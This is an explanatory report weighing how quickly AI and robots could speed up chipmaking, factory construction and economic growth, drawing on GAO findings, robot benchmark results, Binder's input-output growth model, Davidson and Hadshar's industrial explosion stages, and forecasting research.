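AI may help scientists think of hypotheses faster than they can test them, which would move the bottleneck from thinking to experiments.

A laboratory with a growing backlog of ideas can choose better ones to test, but if its equipment already runs all day, it will complete the same number of experiments each month. The F-35 programme could face the same problem if AI wrote its software faster, because it is already short of aircraft to test the software on.

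### Digital models of weapons

A digital twin is a model of a system that automatically exchanges data with the real one. It isn't AI, but AI that helps to design or test a weapon needs accurate data about that weapon, and few programmes are set up to provide it. In its 2026 assessment, GAO asked 48 weapon programmes about digital twins and related tools. The table shows how many had, or planned to have, a tool that met GAO's standard.

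| Tool | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Digital twin of the whole system | 4 of 48 |
| Digital thread, a linked record of design, production and test data | 7 of 48 |
| Digital prototype of the whole system, tested in simulated operating conditions | 4 of 48 |
| Physical prototype connected to a digital twin or thread | 5 of 41 |

Even the four programmes with digital twins are still working out how to carry out their plans. The Navy's MQ-25 drone already has a model, but the model receives new data from manufacturers only once a quarter. Another four programmes are developing or planning models that will never receive live data.

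These numbers are low partly because the programmes are old. The Pentagon requires digital engineering only in programmes that began after 21 December 2023, and it can grant exceptions. Still, GAO thinks some older programmes could benefit from it, such as the one replacing the B-52 bomber's engines.

An Army air defence programme told GAO that building a digital twin, checking it and connecting it to older systems takes significant time. It also expects to negotiate with contractors over who owns the data. Other programmes struggle to share data between classified networks, some of which are physically isolated. AI could write much of the software for a digital twin, but the government would still have to approve its access to classified data, and programmes and contractors would still have to agree on who owns the data.

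The Navy plans to use digital twins in developing its next attack submarine, and expects them to reduce its reliance on physical prototypes and speed up the work. GAO has counted the programmes that use these tools, but its counts don't measure how much time the tools save.

### Construction planning and permits

Exyte makes larger claims for virtual commissioning, its digital model of a fab. The model estimates the plant's energy and water use during the design phase and lets planners try different construction schedules. The company says that using it on a very large fab in Germany will save millions of dollars a year in running costs, and that the service pays for itself in less than six months.

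Those are savings in money and energy. Exyte also advertises benefits to the schedule but doesn't say how many months the German project saved. A good model would plausibly save some, because it could catch the kind of mistake Wachsnicht complains about, where builders discover too late what the tools require.

Permits are harder to speed up from the builder's side. AI can help a company submit a complete application sooner, but that makes little difference if the application waits months for a decision. At TSMC's third Arizona fab, the builders were ready and waiting, so only a quicker decision would have let them start much earlier. Officials could also use AI to check applications, if the law allows it and they trust the results.

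### Robots at work

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The company tried it on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers for the line. Google DeepMind reports a success rate of 96%, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

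The trial was a proof of concept. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. So there is no way to tell whether the robot kept up with a human worker.

It also matters what counts as an attempt. Suppose each container needs ten brackets. If 96% is the success rate for a single bracket, the chance of filling a container without a mistake is:

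0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66, or 66%

Someone would then have to correct a third of the containers. If 96% is the rate for whole containers, the robot is much more useful.

Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks. The company says that, compared with earlier models, success rates rose by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task, and speed rose by 20% to 30%.

#### Language models controlling robots

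General-purpose language models can now also control robots, largely by writing code. Three tests from November 2026 measured how well they do this. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers a simulated humanoid, and Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) includes results from real robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports results from the robotics company XDOF, which used real two-armed robots.

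| Test | Robot | Tasks | Best model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Simulated humanoid | 10 household and light industrial tasks | 61% |
| XDOF | Real, with two arms | 16 handling tasks | 41% |
| Playground | Real | The hardest tasks in one set of tests | About 10% |

Success depends heavily on the task. In the simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor in all ten attempts. But none of the models got any laundry into a washing machine, and they put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. A factory can choose tasks that suit its robots and arrange the parts for them. A construction site is less orderly, and much of the work involves cables and hoses, which bend and tangle a bit like laundry.

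The models are improving quickly. In XDOF's test, the success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to spread out a T-shirt, after other models had failed 143 times. XDOF repeats each task 30 times and has people label the mistakes, so luck is unlikely to explain much of the overall improvement.

Robots are still slow, though. On the hardest tasks, Playground puts the average at about 30 minutes and $115 of AI use per completed task. Those figures appear to include failed attempts. At one success in ten, each attempt would take about three minutes and cost $11.50. If nine attempts in ten succeeded, a completed task would take:

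3 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 3.3 minutes

That is close to what Playground projects for late 2027 if progress continues at its pace since September 2026. The projection requires the robots to fail less often, but not to move faster. At the slower pace of the past two years, the best model would complete only about a quarter of these tasks a year from now. The faster pace has lasted only three months, and most of the recent jump came from two models that set records within eight days.

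Even a slow robot could shorten some projects by working at night or where skilled workers are scarce, as they were at TSMC's first Arizona fab. But some of the lines connected to a fab tool carry toxic gases, and a robot that fails even once in 25 attempts isn't reliable enough to install them.

### Would faster thinking speed up chipmaking?

AI may transform office work before it can do most physical work. Suppose it could do every digital office job, including all computer-based engineering, at ten times human speed. Sceptics argue that chip production still wouldn't grow much faster, because so much of the time goes to steps that faster thinking can't shorten.

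| What has to happen | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Delivery of an EUV machine after the order | 12–18 months |
| Assembly of the machine | 4–5 months |
| Raising the yield of a new, advanced process | 1–2 years |
| Curing concrete to full strength | About a month |
| Running new equipment to expose early faults | Weeks or months |

AI could very quickly analyse the defects that lower a fab's yield, but engineers first have to make the defective wafers. A change in one step can cause a fault hundreds of steps later, and some faults appear only when a fab runs at high volume. Simulations can't yet predict all of these interactions. If the fab's sensors don't record the cause of a fault, analysing their data faster won't reveal it.

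On this view, humanoid robots wouldn't help much either. Machines already move and process the wafers in advanced fabs, and people mostly maintain the equipment. A company can train an entry-level technician in two or three months and a fully qualified one in about two years. That may be quicker than developing a robot it would trust with a $300 million machine.

The sceptical estimate is that AI would raise the growth rate of chip production by 20% to 30% over the next two or three years. SEMI expects capacity for the most advanced chips to grow by about 14% a year, so the new rate would be about 17% to 18%. After three years, the industry would have roughly 8% to 11% more capacity than it would have without AI.

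#### Weak points in the argument

The steps give good reasons to expect delays, but the 20% to 30% figure is an informed guess rather than a calculation based on them. Several of the steps are also weaker than they look.

A long wait for a machine doesn't necessarily limit how many ASML can make in a year. If the wait is 12 to 18 months and assembly takes four or five of them, much of the rest presumably goes to making parts and waiting in the queue. More suppliers and assembly halls would shorten that time. Adding them would itself take time, so this objection matters more over ten years than over two.

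The 14% is also a forecast of what companies will choose to build, not the most they could build. Intel, Samsung and TSMC have all slowed or sped up construction of recent fabs to suit their finances or demand. If AI became valuable enough, companies would order more fabs and machines even if AI didn't help build them.

Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose engineers need four rounds of test wafers to reach a good yield, and each round takes three months in the fab and one month to analyse.

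| | Months per round | Rounds | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Analysis ten times faster | 3.1 | 4 | 12.4 |
| Analysis ten times faster and better | 3.1 | 3 | 9.3 |

Faster analysis alone saves less than a quarter of the time, and skipping one round of experiments saves almost as much again. The sceptical argument includes only the saving from faster analysis. Real fabs overlap their experiments, so the true savings could be larger or smaller.

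Chip companies need workers to build fabs as well as technicians to run them. Exyte cites a SEMI forecast that more than 60,000 chip design and manufacturing jobs in the United States will remain unfilled until 2030, and says the country will need a similar number of workers to build fabs. Robots that could install pipes and tools might therefore help even if they didn't handle wafers.

Some physical work is delayed because the information it depends on isn't ready. GAO reports that missing, inconsistent and unclear work standards slowed production of an Army hypersonic missile, and that the second set of launchers and missiles arrived at least six months late as a result. AI could probably find gaps in written instructions in much less time, but staff would still have to test the corrected instructions on the production line.

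Counting wafers also leaves out improvements to the chips. If AI designed a chip that did twice as much useful work on the same area of silicon, existing fabs could supply twice as much computing power. They would still need months to make the first working copies, but nobody would have to build a new fab.

The sceptics are probably right that faster office work wouldn't add much capacity in the next two or three years. A fab that starts construction today is unlikely to reach volume production in less than two and a half years, even if rushed. Their case is much weaker over a decade, because companies would have time to expand the factories that make chipmaking tools. ASML's output would be an early sign of this expansion. If it rose from about 50 EUV machines a year to 200 within two years, that would show that the delays had more to do with organisation and investment than with physics.

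## Models of an economy that builds its own factories

ASML can expand only if its suppliers do, and they need machines, buildings and electricity from other industries. A growth model can estimate how fast all these industries could expand together. The most detailed model for an automated economy is in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series of posts by Damon Binder, a researcher at the American funder Coefficient Giving. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work of producing physical goods, and calculates that output could then double in about a year, though today's economy would need several years to reach that pace.

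### Input-output tables

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points, according to the summary of the series, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

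Binder uses the 2017 American tables, which cover about 400 industries, and adds data on the machines and buildings each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. Together, the tables and the added data show how much of an economy's output could go into building new factories.

An invented economy with a single industry shows the idea. Its machines are worth $1,000 and produce $900 of goods a year. It uses up $100 of those goods as materials and needs $90 to replace worn-out machines. If it turns everything else into new machines, its growth rate is:

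(900 − 100 − 90) ÷ 1,000 = 0.71 a year

Growth at a steady rate *g* doubles an economy in about 0.69 ÷ *g* years, so this one doubles in just under a year.

With many industries, the same accounts have to balance for every product:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of each industry. *A* gives the materials each industry uses up, such as the steel in a dollar's worth of cars. *B* gives the machines and buildings needed to produce each dollar of yearly output, and *D* gives the cost of replacing them as they wear out. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest *g* for which the accounts balance, and the mix of industries that achieves it.

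In that mix, machinery rises from about 1% of output today to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Most consumer services disappear from the calculation because nobody needs them to build a factory.

### The fastest possible growth

Binder starts with free labour and then adds costs one at a time. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years.

| Costs included | Today's operating hours | Round the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
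|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Adding robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Adding costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Adding construction lags | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Adding consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

He expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots could work nights but machines would still need maintenance. The bottom row matters because the headline figure of one doubling a year assumes that people consume almost none of the new output. A more ordinary balance between consumption and investment roughly doubles the time.

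Robots add little because Binder expects them to be cheap. He assumes a humanoid body costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour, day and night, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. Today's humanoids cost about $100,000 to $300,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes, the doubling time with plants running round the clock rises from 0.9 years to 1.5. That is about 70% longer, so it is hard to see why Binder calls the effect of a tenfold increase insignificant in his summary.

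Energy could slow growth by about as much. Binder estimates that building a fourfold larger economy with today's methods would largely exhaust the world's oil. If solar panels with four hours of battery storage replaced fossil fuels, the doubling time would be 1.5 years before accounting for construction lags, or 1.4 years with nuclear power. The table's allowance for costlier energy is smaller than that, so an economy that gave up fossil fuels would probably grow more slowly than the lower rows suggest.

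### How lead times enter the calculation

The equation above assumes that a machine is productive as soon as it is made. Binder corrects this by adding a lag between making a piece of capital and using it. The average lag is about half the construction time, because builders add materials throughout a project. In a six-month build, the first steel sits idle for six months and the last machine for almost no time.

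The next table shows his results for plants running round the clock, converted from growth rates to doubling times in years.

| Average lag for buildings | No lag for equipment | Half-year lag for equipment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Half a year | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One year | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Two years | 1.4 | 1.5 |

A two-year average lag for buildings corresponds to four years of construction. Even then, the economy doubles in about a year and a half.

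Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* has a one-industry equation that helps to explain why the effect is so modest:

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*)

Here *r* is the growth rate without a lag, and *L* is the lag in years. The plants that open today were paid for from the output of *L* years ago, when the economy was e^(−*gL*) times its current size.

The numbers below are a simplified illustration, not Binder's own results. They come from his equation with *r* = 0.71, which is the rate he finds for plants running round the clock in a 71-industry version of the model.

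| Lag *L* (years) | Growth rate *g* | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 4.5 |

With a one-year lag, for example, the economy was 64% of its present size when builders started on today's new plants, and 0.71 × 0.64 ≈ 0.45. Tripling the lag from one year to three increases the doubling time by only about 50%. Slower growth partly offsets the longer wait, because a slower-growing economy loses less output while its factories are being built.

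The short version approximates the full model reasonably well. With *r* = 0.79 and a half-year lag, it gives a growth rate of 0.59, compared with 0.58 in Binder's calculation.

If the lag is half the construction time, VerWey's average fab would have a lag of about one year. Binder hopes for a shorter lag and thinks robot crews could build most factories in three to six months. He gives Tesla's Shanghai plant, "built in 168 days", as current best practice, but the plant took just over seven months to reach even what appears to have been pilot production. The figure would fit better if it counted working days, since 168 working days take nearly eight months.

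### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy makes too few machines to start growing at the maximum rate. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how fast the economy could change. Binder imagines a planner who decides at every moment which of 71 industries to expand, while keeping consumption at today's level. The model measures time from the point when machines can do all the work.

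He measures progress mainly by the output of utilities, because every industry needs energy and utilities are the slowest essential industry to grow. Machinery and metal production can double within months, since they start small and the planner sends them most of the new investment. Electricity production grows more slowly because it starts large and power stations need a lot of capital.

| Utilities output | Today's operating hours (years) | Round the clock (years) |
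|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times today's | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times today's | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These times assume no construction lag. Binder thinks a realistic lag would be half a year for buildings and about five weeks for equipment, or 0.3 to 0.5 years on average. Including this lag lengthens the first doubling from 2.4 years to about 4.

The next table combines lags with limits on how much of its income the economy invests. It shows how many years pass before utilities output first doubles, assuming plants run round the clock.

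| Average lag | No limit on investment | At most 50% invested | At most 30% invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Half a year | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| One year | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.7 |

A one-year lead time adds about half a year to the doubling time in the steady state, when the economy already has the right mix of industries, but more than three years to the first doubling from today's economy. This is probably because several lead times come one after another. The economy has to build machine tools before it can make more turbines, and turbines before it has more electricity to run the next factories.

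Binder finds that the doubling time rises roughly linearly with the lag. Extending that line to a three-year lag would give a doubling time of about 12 years, though this is only an extrapolation. The lagged version also starts with no plants under construction, which somewhat overstates the time to the first doubling.

The estimates are optimistic in other ways. They assume a planner who knows in advance what every industry will need and never builds the wrong plant. Real investors would make mistakes, and many would wait to see whether the new robots worked. But Binder points out that the economy may already have shifted towards automation by the time machines can do everything, which would shorten the transition.

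In Binder's model, converting existing buildings and machines saves a few months at most, even if the planner can recover nearly all of their value. Much of the surplus capital is housing, and most of the rest makes things that people still need. Car plants did switch to making tanks and aircraft in wartime, but they could supply a particular industry that had started small, while Binder is trying to double the energy supply of a whole country.

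Output can grow quickly even if investors commit only a small share of national income at the start. In a simpler calculation, they put a fixed share of that income into a separate, fully automated economy, which then reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if the share is 13%, and in about twelve if it is 0.1%. The automated economy needs about seven extra doublings to make up for starting 130 times smaller, and each takes roughly a year.

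### Faster methods and cheaper power

So far the robots use the same production methods as American companies in 2017. Those methods suit an economy where workers are expensive and capital is cheap. In Part 3, Binder changes them without assuming any new inventions:

- He removes offices, driver's cabs, payroll departments and other things that exist only because people work there.
- He brings average plants closer to the best ones.
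- He uses cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year.
- He replaces some machinery with extra labour, which robots now supply at about 8% of today's wages.

Shortening construction lags and removing the things that serve human workers gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months. All four changes together give about six and a half. Binder also tries older methods that used more labour and less machinery, taken from American input-output tables going back to 1947. His central estimate is four to eight months.

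Binder is most confident about the offices. The estimates of how far engineers could simplify each kind of machine are much weaker. For the more ambitious version, those estimates came from the AI model Claude, and Binder says no measurements support them.

Part 3 also gives each industry its own lag. For fabs, he allows 90 days for a wafer to go through the line, plus time for construction and commissioning, and then assumes that AI could shorten many of these steps about threefold. He removes all permitting time. He also leaves out queues, so a ship gets twelve months for building the hull, whatever the shipyard's backlog. Leaving out queues makes sense in steady growth, because a backlog is a sign of too little capacity and the model adds capacity wherever it falls short. In the first few years, though, a buyer would still have to wait.

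Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers energy, the industry that takes longest to reproduce itself with current technology. A solar farm today takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. Binder designs a much lighter one, with panels of thin plastic film that unroll on the ground and last for one year instead of 25. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, it would make back the energy used to build it in about ten days. Including the factories that make the parts, and the time to build them, he estimates that such a system could double in about 16 days.

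Nobody makes these panels at scale yet, and their light-absorbing layer depends on perovskites, materials that are still hard to keep stable outdoors. Even if the design worked, the whole economy would take much longer than 16 days to double. In Binder's model, free energy only shortens the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. He adds that robots, vehicles and chips might limit growth more than energy does, since their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse.

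### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, divide the process differently. They expect AI to master office work before physical work, so people would still do the physical labour at first. They call their article a rough research note.

| Stage | What does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following instructions from AI | A one-time rise in output of about tenfold |
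| Robot factories | Robots and other machines | One doubling a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines | One doubling every few days or weeks |

#### Human labour directed by AI

In this stage, workers might carry phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI watch the job and give advice as they go. AI would also plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better instruction could double each worker's output, better management could triple it, and office workers who moved into manual jobs could double the workforce:

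2 × 3 × 2 = 12, or roughly 10

In a short summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, they suggest that this could happen within a few years.

The tenfold figure is probably much too high. The best companies produce more partly because they have better workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the improvement twice. Twice as many workers would also need more tools and materials to produce twice as much. The threefold gain from management is far larger than Binder's estimate. In the American data he uses, plants at the 90th percentile produce about 50% more than average from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close about a third of that gap. That would raise an average plant's output by perhaps 15%.

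#### Robot factories

Once robots can do all the work, they can build more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how fast this growth would be at first. One is based on American manufacturers, which produced about 48 cents of value in 2022 for every dollar of physical capital they owned. At that rate, the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

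The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But robots that doubled every five months would need new factories within weeks. Including the cost of building factories that fast raises the estimated doubling time to one or two years, and savings on human engineers and managers lower it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight.

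Binder also gets a doubling time of about a year, but the two studies aren't independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank him for suggesting the approach based on manufacturers' capital. His version is more complete because it includes the mines and power stations that supply the factories. By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. From past falls in the cost of other products, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three last a year each. The next three would take six months each, then three months each, and so on:

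3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years

If this acceleration continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so something has to stop it. Construction lags would slow it long before then. The next table gives doubling times in months, again using the simplified lag equation and starting from *r* = 0.71.

| Output per unit of capital | No lag | Half-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12 | 15 |
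| 2 times | 6 | 9 |
| 4 times | 3 | 6 |
| 8 times | 1.5 | 4 |

With a half-year lag, making capital eight times as productive speeds up growth less than fourfold. At that point, shortening construction would speed up growth more than improving the machines further, so lead times matter more as technology improves.

#### Nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast the economy could grow in the final stage. Small things generally take less time to build, and some bacteria reproduce within hours. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. If machines the size of cells could build other machines, the physical economy might eventually double in days or weeks.

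They offer this as an upper limit on speed. It is a weak guide to industry because a fruit fly eats organic matter made by other organisms and produces only more flies. Binder says the fastest algae double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or hold up large structures. He still can't rule out doubling times of several days for very small machines that use their power where they generate it.

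### Objections

#### Shortages of a single product

Even a model with hundreds of industries can hide a bottleneck, because one industry may include both simple products and products that only one company can make. Some critics expect advanced chips to be the main limit on growth. Binder replied in a comment on Part 1 that chips make up too small a share of all capital to matter much, and that an industry with long lead times can compensate by building more at once. But he acknowledged that he hadn't studied the question in detail, and that his broad categories might hide such a bottleneck.

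In steady growth, companies can make up for long construction times by building more fabs at once. Suppose the economy grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and a fab takes three years to build. Companies then have to start 4.5 times as much fab capacity each year as they finish, because e^(0.5 × 3) ≈ 4.5. That is expensive but possible if chips are a small part of the economy. At the beginning, however, nobody has started those extra fabs, and extra spending can't finish a three-year project in the first year. Most of the fabs would also need lithography machines from ASML. Chips are therefore a stronger objection to the four-year transition than to the yearly doubling that follows it.

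#### Copies of existing plants

The economy in Binder's model builds more of what American industry already had in 2017, plus robots and data centres. He assumes that engineers have already developed AI and robots that can replace people, and that the computing they need costs about as much as he expects. The lag *L* therefore excludes development times like those of the F-35 or EUV lithography. If the robots need another ten years of work, the growth he models starts ten years later.

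The same simplification could also make growth look too slow. AI that can do all human work could design better factories, and Binder expects it to transform production within a few doublings. He leaves this out of the early parts because input-output tables contain no data on machines that don't exist yet.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, since everyone else could move into that task. This is right for work that most people can learn quickly, but less convincing if the remaining task needs long training, such as repairing lithography machines.

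#### Demand and law

Companies may not want to double their factories every year if nobody buys the products. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, even before people start to want things they can't buy now. But the people who want those goods may not be able to pay for them.

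Governments could also forbid or limit the expansion. Binder thinks they would struggle to maintain such restrictions, because a country that allowed the expansion would soon be much richer and better armed than its rivals. Forethought's page for an interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, describes yearly doubling as possible under "heavy regulation". The lag table supports this if regulation only slows permits, since long lags still allow fast growth. It doesn't cover a law that bans robots from a whole industry, or a treaty between the few countries that can make advanced chips. Binder's argument about competition is plausible, but it is a political judgement for which the input-output tables provide no evidence.

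#### Estimates that may be too slow

Other critics think Binder underestimates the possible speed. In a comment on Part 3, an engineer argued that the largest gain would come from making everything smaller, because most industrial processes run *N* times faster at 1/*N* of the size. The engineer estimated that an economy with machines a fifth of today's size would double in about five weeks. This small economy could then build a full-sized one.

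The estimate is crude, as its author admits, and some processes don't scale this way, including those in ovens and electric motors. Chipmaking would also gain little, since its patterns are already microscopic. But the idea is similar to Davidson and Hadshar's reason for expecting nanotechnology to be fast, and Binder's series applies it only to solar panels.

#### Possible or likely?

Most economists expect growth far below the 100% a year that a yearly doubling requires. RAND used a growth model fitted to economic data to simulate the years from 2025 to 2045, and found that embracing AI agents could raise economic growth by 3.8 percentage points. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines even explosive growth as only about ten times today's rate, or perhaps 20% to 30% a year.

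Part of the difference is in what they measure. Binder counts physical output, and the total value of that output might not rise if the price of a machine falls as quickly as the number of machines grows. But most of the difference comes from the assumption of full automation. Binder argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is in effect predicting that machines won't be able to do all the work, but he doesn't try to show that they will be able to.

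Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, since the tables are good evidence that today's industries could reproduce themselves quickly if labour were no obstacle, but they can't show when robots will be able to do the work or how much of the output their owners would choose to reinvest.

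## Estimating how fast AI could build new capacity

All of these growth models need a figure for how long robots would take to build a factory. Nobody has built one that way yet, so Binder's three to six months is a judgement. People can make such a judgement by looking up how long similar projects took or by working through the steps of the project. Psychologists have compared these two approaches since the 1970s.

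### How well past cases predict new ones

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the difference in a 1979 paper, *Intuitive Prediction*. Kahneman later called working through the steps "the inside view" and looking up similar cases "the outside view". His best-known example is a team he joined in Israel to write a school course on decision-making. Its members, including an expert on school courses, expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. The expert then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

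Experiments show the same pattern. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took just over 55. Even their predictions of how long it would take if everything went badly averaged only 49 days. In another experiment, about 30% of students finished a computer assignment by the date they had predicted. The share rose to about 60% when the researchers asked students to connect their prediction to how earlier assignments had gone.

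Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner collects similar finished projects, works out how far each exceeded its estimate, and raises the new estimate accordingly. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data, rail projects took an average of 48% longer than planned, so a railway planned for five years would get a forecast of 7.4 years.

An early use of the method, on the cost of a tram line in Edinburgh, had mixed results. The planners' basic estimate was £255 million. To have an 80% chance of staying within budget, the data on past rail projects called for another 57%:

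255 × 1.57 ≈ £400 million

The line cost £776 million, was shorter than planned and opened about three years late. The outside-view estimate was closer than the planners' estimate, but still covered only about half the cost. An 80% forecast should fail one time in five, so a single failure doesn't discredit the method.

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested reference class forecasting more systematically in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*. They used data on real projects to compare it with two standard methods, simulating a project's plan many times with random delays and extrapolating from the progress made so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both time and cost. But their projects, like the students' assignments, involved people doing familiar work with familiar tools.

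### When the new case is different

Kahneman and Tversky had a formula for combining the two views:

forecast = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

Here *r* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well people's own estimates have predicted results in that class of project. Suppose that new Western factories take 24 months on average, and an engineer expects robots to build one in seven. If *r* is 0.3, the forecast is:

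24 + 0.3 × (7 − 24) ≈ 19 months

If *r* is 0.8, it is about ten months. Forecasters normally find *r* by comparing old estimates with results, but there are no results for robot-built factories. So an optimist and a sceptic who agree on the formula and the 24 months could still differ by most of a year.

They might also disagree about the 24 months, because a robot-built factory for humanoids could be compared with Chinese car plants, Western factories, wartime conversions or first-of-a-kind projects. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) uses the phrase "reference class tennis" for arguments in which people keep answering one comparison with another.

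Some parts of a record remain useful even when the technology changes completely. Records of Atlantic crossings by ship don't help predict how long a flight takes, but they might still be a fair guide to the wait at customs. The dispute about AI is largely over how much of a construction project AI would speed up, as planes did the crossing, and how much would take about as long as before.

### The case for slow change

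Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the sceptical position in an April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, and restate it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that AI has its effects when people deploy it, and that many of the limits on deployment lie outside the AI system, so a better design can't remove them. They divide the path from invention to impact into four stages, each with its own speed limit: new methods, products, early use, and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks.

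In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same argument, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, once owners rearranged their buildings and work around many small motors.

Applied to construction, the argument is that even a brilliant designer has to wait for test results, deliveries and permits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if its capabilities advance rapidly, so a more capable model is not in itself evidence against their view.

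In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. But they expect progress to be uneven, because some experiments have to be done in sequence and many institutions keep rigid schedules. For example, in 2020 American regulators met to consider a COVID vaccine almost a month after its developers had announced the trial results, perhaps partly because a rule requires 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

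The electrification example applies less to new factories than to old ones. A company building on an empty site has no old layout to rearrange, and it can plan the work around robots from the start. It still needs customers, suppliers and permission to build.

### The case for a sharp fall in build times

The opposing view is that projects take so long mainly because skilled people are scarce, owners aren't in much of a hurry and peacetime rules slow the work. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, gives the most detailed version of this view. In the scenario, AI surpasses people at every kind of mental work in late 2027. The United States and China then create special zones that waive most regulations. AI directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of 2028 the factories are making a million robots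 a month.

The scenario assumes that companies convert factories about five times as fast as in the Second World War, a guess it describes as reasonable but "very uncertain". The main argument for this speed is that AI could instruct every worker and track every supplier at once. The scenario also cites a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built a giant data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, but discounts it heavily.

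Scott Alexander, another co-author of AI 2027, explains the wartime comparison in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The American government asked Ford to build a bomber factory, Willow Run, and three years later the factory was finishing a bomber every hour. Ford had nearly unlimited money, government support, talented managers and existing factories to draw on. Alexander expects superintelligent AI to obtain all of these and says the scenario cuts the three years to one, though he admits he is sceptical. That is a threefold speed-up, and a fivefold one would cut the time to about seven months.

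Willow Run also gives the sceptics some support. Consolidated Aircraft had already designed the bomber. Even with that head start and wartime priority, Ford needed about a year and a half from the start of the plant's construction to finish its first aircraft, and considerably longer to reach one an hour. Worker shortages and frequent design changes slowed it down. Robots could ease the worker shortages, but the design changes came largely from the military learning in combat what the aircraft needed.

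The figure of a million robots a month is also hard to judge, because *AI 2027* counts robots of every kind, including many that can't move around. It amounts to 12 million a year, more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030, after three years of surging demand and with people in charge. But the world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners.

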